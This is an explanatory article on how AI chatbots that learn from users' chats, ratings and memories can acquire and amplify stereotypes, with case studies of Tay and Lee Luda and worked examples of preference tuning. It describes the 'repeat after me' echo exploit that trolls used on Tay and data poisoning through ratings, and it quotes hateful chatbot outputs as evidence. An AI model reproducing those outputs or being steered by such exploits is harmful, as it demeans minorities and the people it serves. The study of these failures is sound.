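# Stereotyping and discrimination by AI systems that learn from their users

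## What it means for an AI system to learn from its users

A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because of what its users write, rate or do. Chatbots are a familiar example. Companies train new versions on people's conversations, adjust them to people's ratings, and let them look up people's posts or keep notes about users. Most of what these systems learn is harmless or useful, like a new slang word or a preference for shorter answers. But users also have prejudices about religious, ethnic and sexual minorities, and the basic learning methods don't distinguish a prejudice from a slang word. A system that learns a prejudice can repeat it to other people and then learn from their responses. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

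### Weights and context

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, and its answers depend on its weights and its context. Weights are numbers inside the model that are set during training and persist between conversations. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the model does something useful. Context is the text the model receives when it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any posts or web pages from a search, and any stored notes about the user.

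A model can often use a user's correction in its context to work out a better answer, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from chat logs, notes that the improvement disappears once the correction is gone. To keep the improvement, the developer has to train it into the model's weights. A chatbot that "remembers" someone therefore hasn't necessarily learned anything in the strict sense. Transformer compares such a chatbot to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

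A prejudice is harder to remove from a model's weights than from the documents it searches. If a search keeps bringing up a hateful document, somebody can delete it. A prejudice in the weights can't be deleted this way because, as Anthropic (the company behind the chatbot Claude) explains to its users, models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares changing such a pattern to brain surgery and adds that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

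### Updating in batches and updating all the time

A developer can change the weights after every message, but the normal practice is to save up data and train in rounds. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented a Meta chatbot whose purpose was to keep learning from the public, yet a footnote to the word "continually" in the paper's title explains that training would happen in successive large batches. The big commercial chatbots follow the same pattern, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: the company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, and nothing a user types changes the weights between releases.

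The rounds can be very short, though. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor updates its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and ships the result. One cycle takes about five hours. This is still batch learning, because there is a pause between learning and release in which someone can check the new version. Whether the pause helps depends on what they check for, and tests meant to catch a decline in coding ability would presumably miss a slight increase in bigotry.

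Continuous updating has no such pause. Transformer warns that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it changed with every piece of feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a slower version of the problem that doesn't require bad actors. Some users push back when a model refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, a model that updates on user satisfaction could learn from this pushback to refuse less. The example concerns computer security, but people also push back when a chatbot declines to generalise about a minority, and the same process would apply. Both warnings are thought experiments, and in January 2026 the Oxford article still described continual learning at scale as some way off for the most advanced models.

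### Three routes from the user to the system

AI systems learn from their users most directly by training on their words. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced a similar choice for consumers in 2025.

The simplest way to train a model on what users write is to have it copy the human side of the conversation. Shuster and colleagues note that this works only where the two sides are roughly symmetric, as in small talk. People who give instructions to an assistant do not want instructions back. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes one alternative for assistants. The developer shows the same model the earlier conversation along with the user's follow-up message, and records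 how it would have answered had it seen that message beforehand. Training then pulls the model's first answer towards this hindsight answer. If a user complains that an answer was too kind to some minority, the model is therefore trained towards the answer it would have given had it known of the complaint.

A model can also learn prejudice from ratings and reactions, even if users write nothing prejudiced themselves, because they can approve of prejudiced answers the model wrote. Preference tuning trains a model to be more likely to give answers that people rated higher, and a thumbs up is an obvious source of such ratings. At OpenAI, giving a thumbs up or down can allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Models can also learn from reactions that users don't intend as ratings. Jackson and colleagues track whether users keep the model's edits to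 their code and whether they send annoyed follow-ups.

The remaining route puts users' content into the context without changing the weights. BlenderBot 3 had one component that summarized a user's last message in a short note, such as "I have a black cat", and another that determined when to retrieve a note for a later reply. ChatGPT has a much larger version, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources.

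Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, can use all of these routes. X tells its users that Grok can search public posts in real time to answer a question, that public posts and chats with Grok may be used for training, and that giving a thumbs up or down may add the conversation to the training data. X also warns that a model already in service, such as the one behind X's recommendations, can keep learning from ordinary use even after someone has opted out. It does not explain the mechanism, so this could mean changing the model's weights or only its context.

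How long an effect lasts and whom it reaches depend mostly on where the content ends up.

| What the user supplies | Where it ends up | How long it lasts | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that go into training | Weights | Until the developer replaces the model or trains the effect away | Everyone who uses that model |
| Ratings and reactions | Weights | The same | Everyone who uses that model |
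| Public posts that a search can find | Context | One answer at a time, for as long as the post stays public | Anyone whose question brings up the post |
| Saved memories | Context | Until the user deletes them | Normally that user alone |

A user who switches off training at Anthropic keeps new chats out of future models, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, earlier chats stay in models already trained and in training already under way. Users who leave the setting on agree to let Anthropic keep their chats for five years, long enough for one conversation to be used in training several successive models. The rows of the table can also overlap, because OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models if the user's training setting is on. A note saved as context for one user can then affect the weights of a model that serves everyone.

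### One remark, followed round the loop

Suppose a landlord who has had one bad tenant is asking a chatbot about a flat and types, "Muslim tenants never pay on time." The training setting is on, so the conversation goes into the developer's next batch of training data with millions of others. A filter that looks for slurs and threats doesn't remove the sentence, because it contains neither.

When the developer trains a new version of the model, one user's sentence among millions hardly changes the weights, and often it has no further effect. It has more effect if many other users say similar things, or if the idea fits an association the model already has. The effect also grows if the sentence is repeated by adversarial users, people who deliberately try to make a system say or learn something harmful, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

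Some months later, another landlord asks the new version to help choose between two applicants, one named Yusuf. The chatbot suggests asking Yusuf for a larger deposit, without mentioning religion.

The second landlord doesn't know whether Yusuf pays on time, but the chatbot's advice sounds prudent, so the landlord thanks it and clicks the thumbs up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a similar problem in customer-service tasks that had nothing to do with prejudice. Small language models were retrained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good, over 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read the reactions of simulated customers, who could not see whether the system had done what they asked. The judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of what the system learned from were failures for which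 the customer had thanked it. The same problem arises with the landlord's chatbot because a reaction contains no information that the user did not have, and Yusuf, who could have corrected the chatbot, is not in the conversation.

In the next training round the data include the chatbot's own advice, with a user's approval attached. The first landlord is no longer needed.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) derives its categories from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected systems change over time, and checks them against 24 papers on automated decisions. By its scheme, at least three kinds of feedback loop are running here. The system's output shapes the data used to retrain it, which is an ML model feedback loop. The output may also change the second landlord's opinion of Muslim tenants (an individual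 feedback loop) and who uses the product at all (a sampling feedback loop). The paper's example of a sampling loop is voice assistants that understand non-native speakers badly. Those speakers give up, so the remaining recordings come from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse for non-native speakers. Muslim users who notice how the chatbot talks about them might leave in the same way, and the system would then lose their thumbs-down ratings.

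Amplification, a rise in the strength or frequency of a bias from one training round to the next, is only one possible result of the loop. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. If the second landlord had replied that Yusuf's name was no reason for a larger deposit, the same process would have carried the correction forward.

If the remark enters through the context, the loop is shorter and needs no training. The remark could affect the advice the first landlord gets next week if it is saved as a memory, or appear in an answer to a stranger the same day if it is posted publicly.

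### Stereotype, discrimination and two kinds of harm

The landlord's sentence is a stereotype, a general belief about a group that is applied to its members regardless of their individual differences. The larger deposit is discrimination, which means treating people worse because they belong to a group. The two often occur together, but a person can believe a stereotype without acting on it, and a system can discriminate without producing any text about the group.

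Researchers also classify the harms by what the victim loses. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, such as in demeaning or stereotyped answers. Allocative harm comes from denying members of a group a job, loan, service or other good. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the AI company DeepMind, uses the term "allocational" and gives examples that show how different the two kinds of harm can look.

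For religion, they cite tests in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, completed analogies about "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases, a crude form of representational harm. Their example for sexual orientation is subtler. When someone asks what a family is, the model answers that it is a man and a woman who marry and have children, which excludes same-sex couples without insulting them. As an example of allocative harm, they say that software that analyses CVs may recommend members of historically disadvantaged groups less often. Applied to ethnicity, this would mean that an applicant misses an interview because of their surname and never finds out why.

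Some stereotyping can't be seen in any single answer. Weidinger and colleagues call it "distributional", meaning that the pattern shows only across many outputs. There might be a good reason to suggest a larger deposit once, but not for a thousand such suggestions that track the applicants' names. Stereotypes also vary by place. Caste shapes discrimination in India but not everywhere, so a developer elsewhere may not recognise a caste stereotype when a user types one.

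### Three ways of failing to unlearn

People say that a system "fails to unlearn" when it keeps producing a prejudice that its developer wanted to remove. The phrase covers three situations that need different fixes.

In the simplest case, the landlord's remark passed the filter and stayed in the training data. Nobody tried to make the system unlearn it, so the fault lies in what the developer let into the data.

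Alternatively, the developer may have suppressed the prejudice without removing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. A rule that blocks any sentence about Muslims and unpaid rent is suppression, and Yusuf still faces the larger deposit. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar case at Amazon, where a recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected the tool for such terms, but it continued to disadvantage women because the company's past hiring had done so, and Amazon dropped the project.

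The third possibility is that the removal worked and the system then learned the prejudice again. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or associations. Even if a developer does this perfectly, the next batch of user data can teach the model the same remark again if the users, the filter and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings haven't changed. A test on the day after the removal would show nothing wrong.

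The last two problems also appear on a small scale in ChatGPT's memory controls, where the user can see what is happening. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete the source. Deleting what the memory summary shows and turning memory off does remove the remembered information, but the old chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

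## Training on what users say: Tay and Lee Luda

A model trained on users' words learns to imitate them, including their prejudices. Microsoft's Tay made this risk famous in 2016, as did the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda in the winter of 2020–21. The evidence that trolls taught Tay to produce hateful messages is thinner than the story's fame suggests, and most of the evidence on Luda points to a different cause, though people tend to blame trolls in both cases.

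### How imitation works

A language model learns by predicting the next word. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The training procedure computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually followed. It then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

Suppose a million chat messages include 50 that begin "Jains are", and the next word is "kind" in 30 of them and "awful" in 20. If the model gives "awful" a probability of 10% and "kind" the other 90%, its average penalty on these messages is 0.98. If it gives "awful" 70%, the average is 0.87. The average is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "awful" 40%, which is its share in these messages, so training pushes the model towards 40% whatever the two words mean.

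The model's answer about Jains depends on what people write when Jains come up, so it hardly matters that only 20 messages in a million here are contemptuous of them. This makes small groups easy targets. If trolls added 50 messages reading "Jains are awful" and 50 reading "Teachers are awful", the model's answer about Jains would change more, because people talk about teachers far more often.

| Sentence | "Awful" before the trolls | "Awful" after the trolls |
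|---|---|---|
| "Jains are ..." | 20 of 50 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| "Teachers are ..." | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,050 of 10,050 (10.4%) |

A chatbot that always picks the most probable word would have called Jains kind before the trolls arrived. Afterwards, it would call them awful every time, though its answer about teachers wouldn't change.

Real models are more complicated than this. They carry over what they learn from one phrase to similar ones, so hostile sentences about one religion can affect answers about another. Developers of today's assistants also add training that discourages insults. But Tay and Luda were made for small talk, where the goal is to imitate people, which takes very little understanding. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, to answer a question about the Holocaust, Tay had to identify the word as a noun and draw associations from its training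 material and later conversations.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016, giving it the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. eWeek reported that the company had built it from anonymised public data and from text written by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but accounts of how this would work differ. According to Fortune (2016), Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database describes a more ambitious plan, in which Tay would pick up patterns of language from its conversations and use them in later ones. A troll could make Tay's replies worse for everyone under the second design, but mainly for himself under the first.

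Users of /pol/, a board on the website 4chan that is known for trolling, opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 that morning. They goaded Tay for hours, more or less at random and without much success. Nearly six hours after the thread began, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

By the evening Tay was praising Hitler. It signed off just past midnight with a tweet about needing sleep, after roughly 95,000 tweets in 16 hours. On Thursday morning Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets.

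Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes its first statement: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Later on Thursday, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and attributed the failure to a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability. The first statement suggests that Tay learned the inappropriate responses, but the other two would fit a badly chosen echo command just as well.

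Tay came back briefly on 30 March. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes it talking to itself and several other accounts, and posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. There was no racism this time, but Tay was replying to its own output, which is a small feedback loop.

### What Tay echoed and what it may have learned

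Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) lists remarks by Tay, including a claim that the Holocaust was "made up", a call to put Black people in concentration camps and support for a genocide of Mexicans. The list doesn't show which remarks Tay composed and which users dictated.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) made that separation, in spite of its headline. Its reporter searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. A program needs no learning to do this. A parrot command with no list of banned words is enough, and Ingram found no sign that Microsoft had automated filters even for racist labels. (Lee wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering". Both could be true if the filters covered certain topics and not individual words.)

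Tay made other remarks without such a prompt. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It wrote that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, was "a hero & is a stunning, beautiful woman", but also replied that she wasn't a real woman. It called feminism a cancer and also wrote "i love feminism now".

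The Verge took these replies as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. The replies contradicted each other, as one would expect from a model that imitates many people with different opinions. But the contradictions don't show whether Tay got these opinions from its users or from its original training data. That data came from public sources and presumably included many arguments about Jenner and feminism, so Tay might have given the same answers to a polite user in its first hour.

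Testing whether Tay learned racism from Twitter users would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the trolls arrived, using an account that had never insulted anyone. Microsoft had the logs for such a comparison but did not publish one. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out that the apology did not identify the vulnerability. Microsoft also did not disclose how many of the tweets were echoes, whether the echoed text went into Tay's learning, or whether the weights changed during those 16 hours. The echo command is the best-supported explanation for the worst tweets. The claim that Twitter taught Tay racism in a day may be partly true, but the public evidence is too limited to confirm it.

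### Xiaoice, and whether Microsoft should have known

Microsoft had some reason for confidence. According to Fortune, its earlier chatbot Xiaoice was already talking with 15 million people through the Chinese social network Weibo. The Harvard student essay *TayTweets with Trolls* notes that Xiaoice also learned from its users, and attributes Tay's trouble to learning in public. That is plausible, because trolls on Twitter get an audience whenever they succeed. Chinese censorship may also have kept some abuse out of Xiaoice's conversations. However, the two chatbots differed in language, audience and platform, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. It does show that a company can't treat a good record with one group of users as a safety test for another.

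Outsiders were less surprised than Microsoft. The computer scientist Kris Hammond said, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming," in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016). Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who had warned about learning software since 2008, make the fullest version of this complaint in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017).

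Miller and colleagues contrast learning software with ordinary software, whose code stays fixed after a company tests and releases it. When ordinary software goes wrong, somebody usually understands the code well enough to trace the error. Learning software keeps changing after testing, and its developers may be unable to trace a bad output to a particular cause. They therefore can't predict what the system will do, but they do know that it may do something unforeseen. Miller and colleagues conclude that learning software "always has this sort of vulnerability" and that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse for releasing it.

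They ask developers to control the environment in which a system first learns, to be open about what they don't know, and to test and filter more than they would for other software. They also want outside review, like that of the ethics boards that approve university experiments on people. For Tay, they say that Microsoft owed the public at least human monitoring in the first 24 hours, and that this would have stopped every offensive tweet from being seen. At a hundred tweets a minute, that would have required a large staff or a much slower Tay. The AI expert Azeem Azhar, whom Ingram quotes, thought slower replies were an acceptable trade-off.

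The argument's weak point is its diagnosis. If the echo command caused most of the damage, Tay is a poor example of the dangers of learning, because a chatbot that didn't learn would have failed in the same way. One had already done so in 2015, when, as Ingram recalls, the website Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot, designed to retweet fans' messages, to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. This precedent makes Microsoft's failure more foreseeable, but for a simpler reason than the one Miller and colleagues give.

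Their warning about learning software would hold without Tay, though, because a system trained to imitate unfiltered messages will reproduce them.

### Lee Luda and the private chats behind it

Lee Luda (some English reports write "Iruda") was a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it in late December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it within a month.

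Scatter Lab built Luda from conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app. It had collected them through two other products, mainly Science of Love, which analysed people's chats and told them whether the other person was interested. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* points out that only the person who uploaded a chat could have agreed to this, while the other person had no way of knowing.

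The clearest description of how Luda used people's messages comes from South Korea's privacy regulator, whose findings appear in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply database, and Luda answered by selecting one of them. Luda's replies were therefore sentences that real women had typed to somebody else, rather than text composed word by word.

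On 30 December, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated forum and set off a public argument. Screenshots of Luda's discriminatory replies followed. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reported that Luda, when asked about lesbians, said "I really hate them, they look disgusting". South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reported that Luda said it "hated" Black people and would "rather die" than live with a disability, and that it told someone who asked about transgender people, "Don't repeat the same question. I said I don't like them."

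On 8 January Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, defended the chatbot in a blog post, saying that a keyword filter could not stop every inappropriate conversation. On 11 January, facing growing accusations about privacy as well, the company apologised and suspended the service.

### Who taught Luda?

The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) gives an account of Luda that resembles Tay's. It says users exploited Luda's personalisation feature to train it to produce hate speech against women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people. The Korea Herald's subheading likewise says that Luda was "taught hate speech".

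The same Korea Herald article contains evidence against this. Kim rejected the comparison with Tay, saying that Luda would not immediately learn from users' conversations. Buaeri reports in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that the company was still preparing such training and expected the first results within the first quarter of 2021. If so, Luda went offline before it had learned anything from its own users. Oh also writes that it did not learn from conversations after its release. Kim had an interest in playing down the resemblance to Tay, but blaming trolls would have been an easier excuse, and Kim's account makes Scatter Lab's own data the most likely source of the hate speech.

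Users' screenshots offer a more independent check. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 639 conversations that people had posted to a Luda forum between 1 and 8 January, before trolls arrived there in numbers. Four researchers developed categories for the topic of each conversation and whether the user was testing the chatbot. They found no sign of a test in about half of the conversations. The main content of 61 conversations was hate speech or controversial social issues. In some of these, Luda raised the controversial matter first, which astonished users who hadn't meant to provoke it. These cases show that Luda could do this without provocation, but not how often it did, because the paper doesn't give their number and people post screenshots of whatever surprises them.

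In its apology, Scatter Lab said it had immediately filtered any hateful expressions about particular groups that it found during beta testing, Buaeri reports in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. So the problem was already visible before the public launch.

Oh raises a fair objection to blaming the chats, asking why heterosexual couples' messages would be full of hatred for gay people. Nobody outside the company knows what the messages contained, but a small share of contemptuous ones could have been enough. If only one in 100,000 were contemptuous, a database of 100 million would still hold a thousand, and Luda had to retrieve just one that seemed to fit a question about lesbians.

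The sentence "I really hate them, they look disgusting" may not have been about lesbians. According to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, Scatter Lab described the reply database as a collection of individual, independent sentences, so the remark could originally have been about cockroaches. In that case, the prejudice arose when the algorithm selected it as a likely reply from a young woman to a mention of lesbians. The public record doesn't show whether the algorithm learned this from hostile conversations among the 9.4 billion messages or matched the sentence badly.

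Users probably produced some of the screenshots by steering Luda. Oh notes that Luda remembered details from earlier in a conversation, so a persistent user could lead it towards a hateful answer and post the result. But this would change only the context of that user's chat, so it would not explain what Luda said to other users. The evidence favours the private chats and the way Luda selected from them as the main cause, with some steering by users as well. There is no good evidence that users changed Luda's weights.

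### What each explanation would fix

If trolls had retrained Luda, Scatter Lab should have screened new messages, banned the worst users and restored the launch-day version. But if the prejudice came from the private chats, the launch-day version already had it, and filtering messages or banning users would not have removed the prejudiced replies from the database. Scatter Lab would have had to clean or replace the source data, and test how Luda answered questions about lesbians, disabled people and other groups before releasing it to the public.

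A keyword filter on the replies wouldn't have been enough either. "I really hate them" contains no slur, names no group, and is homophobic only as an answer to a particular question. To catch it, a filter has to check the question and the reply together. Scatter Lab could sort its data carefully when it chose to. Oh found that the company had removed messages about military service and professional work because they didn't suit a female student.

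In early January, Kim planned to train Luda on hostile conversations, with signals to teach it which language was bad. This might have helped Luda respond to abuse, but by itself it would not have removed any contemptuous sentences from the reply database. A week after Kim's blog post, the company decided to discard both the database and the model. It was in the middle of a privacy scandal and gave users' concerns as the reason, but the decision also addressed the more likely cause of the hate speech.

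The authorities punished Scatter Lab only for breaching privacy, not for what Luda said about minorities. In April 2021 the regulator imposed 103.3 million won (about $93,000). Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* breaks this down into a fine of 55.5 million and a penalty of 47.8 million for eight violations of privacy law, which included using the chats without proper consent and collecting data from children under 14. In June 2025 a Seoul court also awarded up to 400,000 won each to people whose chats the company had used, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, and the company appealed.

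Luda returned on 27 October 2022. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new version generated its own sentences instead of sending stored ones written by people. Scatter Lab had replaced personal details in the training data with pseudonyms, and it added a model to detect abusive users and a system of penalties for them. Generating new sentences stops a stranger's words from turning up in a chat, but a generative model can still learn contempt from its training data, and pseudonyms don't remove the opinions in that data.

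The company reported that 99.56% of the new Luda's replies were safe, which leaves 4,400 unsafe replies per million. Because the company drew the sample at random and most small talk doesn't mention lesbians or disabled people, a chatbot could get the same score and still insult those groups nearly every time they came up.

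## Learning from users' ratings and reactions

Tay and Luda reproduced what people wrote. Today's assistants also learn from ratings and reactions, so someone who would never type an insult about a minority can still make such insults more likely by laughing at one and clicking the thumbs up.

### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Traditionally, paid raters with written guidelines made these choices, but a user's thumbs up can be used instead.

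Nobody can rate every answer a model might give, so the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for turning two rewards into a probability, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

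Here exp(r) is e (about 2.718) to the power r. A's chance depends only on the gap between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, it gives 73%, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it gives 88%.

The reward model's training penalty is −ln p, as in next-word training, but here p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The average penalty is again lowest when the probability matches the real share. If 75 out of 100 raters pick A, training pushes the gap between A's and B's scores towards 1.1, which gives A a probability of 75%. The reward model therefore records how the vote split, but not who voted which way or why.

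Next, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Without a restraint, the language model could drift towards any odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, and training maximises

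average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model writes. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old model. A high β keeps the new model close to the old one, including in any prejudices the old one had.

Some methods skip the reward model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for two of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) as the reward and applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to the language model itself. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a like or dislike for a single answer, which suits thumbs-up data. Both formulas include a comparison with the old model, which restrains how far the new model moves from it.

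### How a majority outvotes a minority

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users belong to a majority and 5% to a religious minority. When users ask for a joke about a wedding in the minority community, the chatbot can tell a stereotyped one or a neutral one.

| Answer | Liked by majority users (95%) | Liked by minority users (5%) | Liked by all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped joke | 60% | 5% | 57.25% |
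| Neutral answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The stereotyped joke wins by 7.25 points, although almost everyone it is about dislikes it. This can happen without adversarial users, since everyone here rates honestly. With the same tastes, the neutral answer would win only if the minority made up more than 18% of the raters.

The effect on the chatbot's answers depends on β. Suppose the old model told the stereotyped joke 10% of the time, and the developer uses the share of likes as the reward. The new model that maximises the objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With β at 0.1, the stereotyped joke rises from 10% to 19%. With β at 0.02, it rises to 81%. A modest lead in the ratings can therefore become a very large lead in the answers if the developer sets β low.

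The average also ignores how strongly people feel. A majority user who smiled and a minority user who felt humiliated each count once.

Adversarial users can add to the problem. Hillel and colleagues showed that even a single user's ratings can change a model's answers to everyone. Detecting such users is a separate task and would not help with the wedding joke.

### Do people and reward models favour stereotypes?

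The 60% in the example is invented, but there is some evidence that stereotypes make jokes more popular. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six language models finish 10,000 joke set-ups from Reddit, then scored the jokes with a program trained to predict Reddit upvotes. Stereotyped jokes scored up to 10% higher, depending on the model. A developer who trained a chatbot to maximise this score would be training it to stereotype.

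Dogra and colleagues also used people's judgments of satirical headlines written by AI models. Among GPT-4's headlines, 21% of those that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9% of the others. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. However, the GPT-4 percentages represent about 8 of 39 headlines and 5 of 55, and a language model was used to classify which ones contained stereotypes. The result also doesn't separate the opinions of majority and minority readers, so it supports only part of the example.

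Elle directly tested seven reward models that anyone can download. In one test item, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds that one of them confessed. Some of the reward models tended to give stereotyped answers the highest reward, though the favoured stereotypes varied. Adding instructions to the prompt didn't reliably steer the models away from their biases.

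Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of prejudiced text, so this bias may predate the ratings. Elle's test can't separate the two sources. Either way, a language model trained on these rewards would learn to give the stereotyped answers.

Models don't always end up closest to the views of their largest group of raters, either. In Elle's comparison with American opinion surveys, the reward models most closely matched the views of people from the South who had less formal education. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which the opinions in language models' output were closer to those of liberal, educated and Western people. Ratings are one of several influences on a model, and the outvoting example considers only that one.

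### Other ways of counting the votes

Recruiting a more diverse group of raters may not be enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a diverse group can still produce a one-sided reward model if the developer averages the disagreement away. In the wedding example, all of the minority users had voted, but they were outnumbered.

*Hidden Consensus* also found that for 79% of the prompts it examined, at least one answer besides the winner was acceptable to a majority of raters. Developers often have more than one popular answer to choose from, so they could pick one that a minority doesn't find insulting, with little loss to everyone else. A reward model that identifies only a single winner removes this choice.

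Another option is to train separate reward models for people with different tastes. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A shared reward model matched 56% of one group's choices but only about 40% of the other two groups' choices. Separate reward models raised the figures to between 64% and 73%. This is weak evidence about minorities, because no group was smaller than the others and they differed only in preferred style. But it suggests that a shared model can serve some groups badly even when the groups are the same size.

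Giving more weight to a small group is also risky, because "minority" can mean any small group of raters. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested a reward model designed to protect minorities as small as 1% of raters. The model's minority win rate was 34%, barely above the 33% of an earlier design. In that test, the majority cared mostly about harmless answers and the minority cared only about helpful ones, so the model was protecting raters who didn't mind harm. A method that gives more weight to a 5% religious minority could do the same for a 5% minority of bigots, unless someone decides which group deserves it.

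*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, takes the opposite approach, treating minority ratings as unreliable and trying to reduce their influence. That may be sensible when a rater mistakenly chose the blurrier of two pictures, but for the wedding joke it would discount the only ratings that showed the problem.

### Hearts and thumbs in live products

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used people's reactions to train its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on an answer, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

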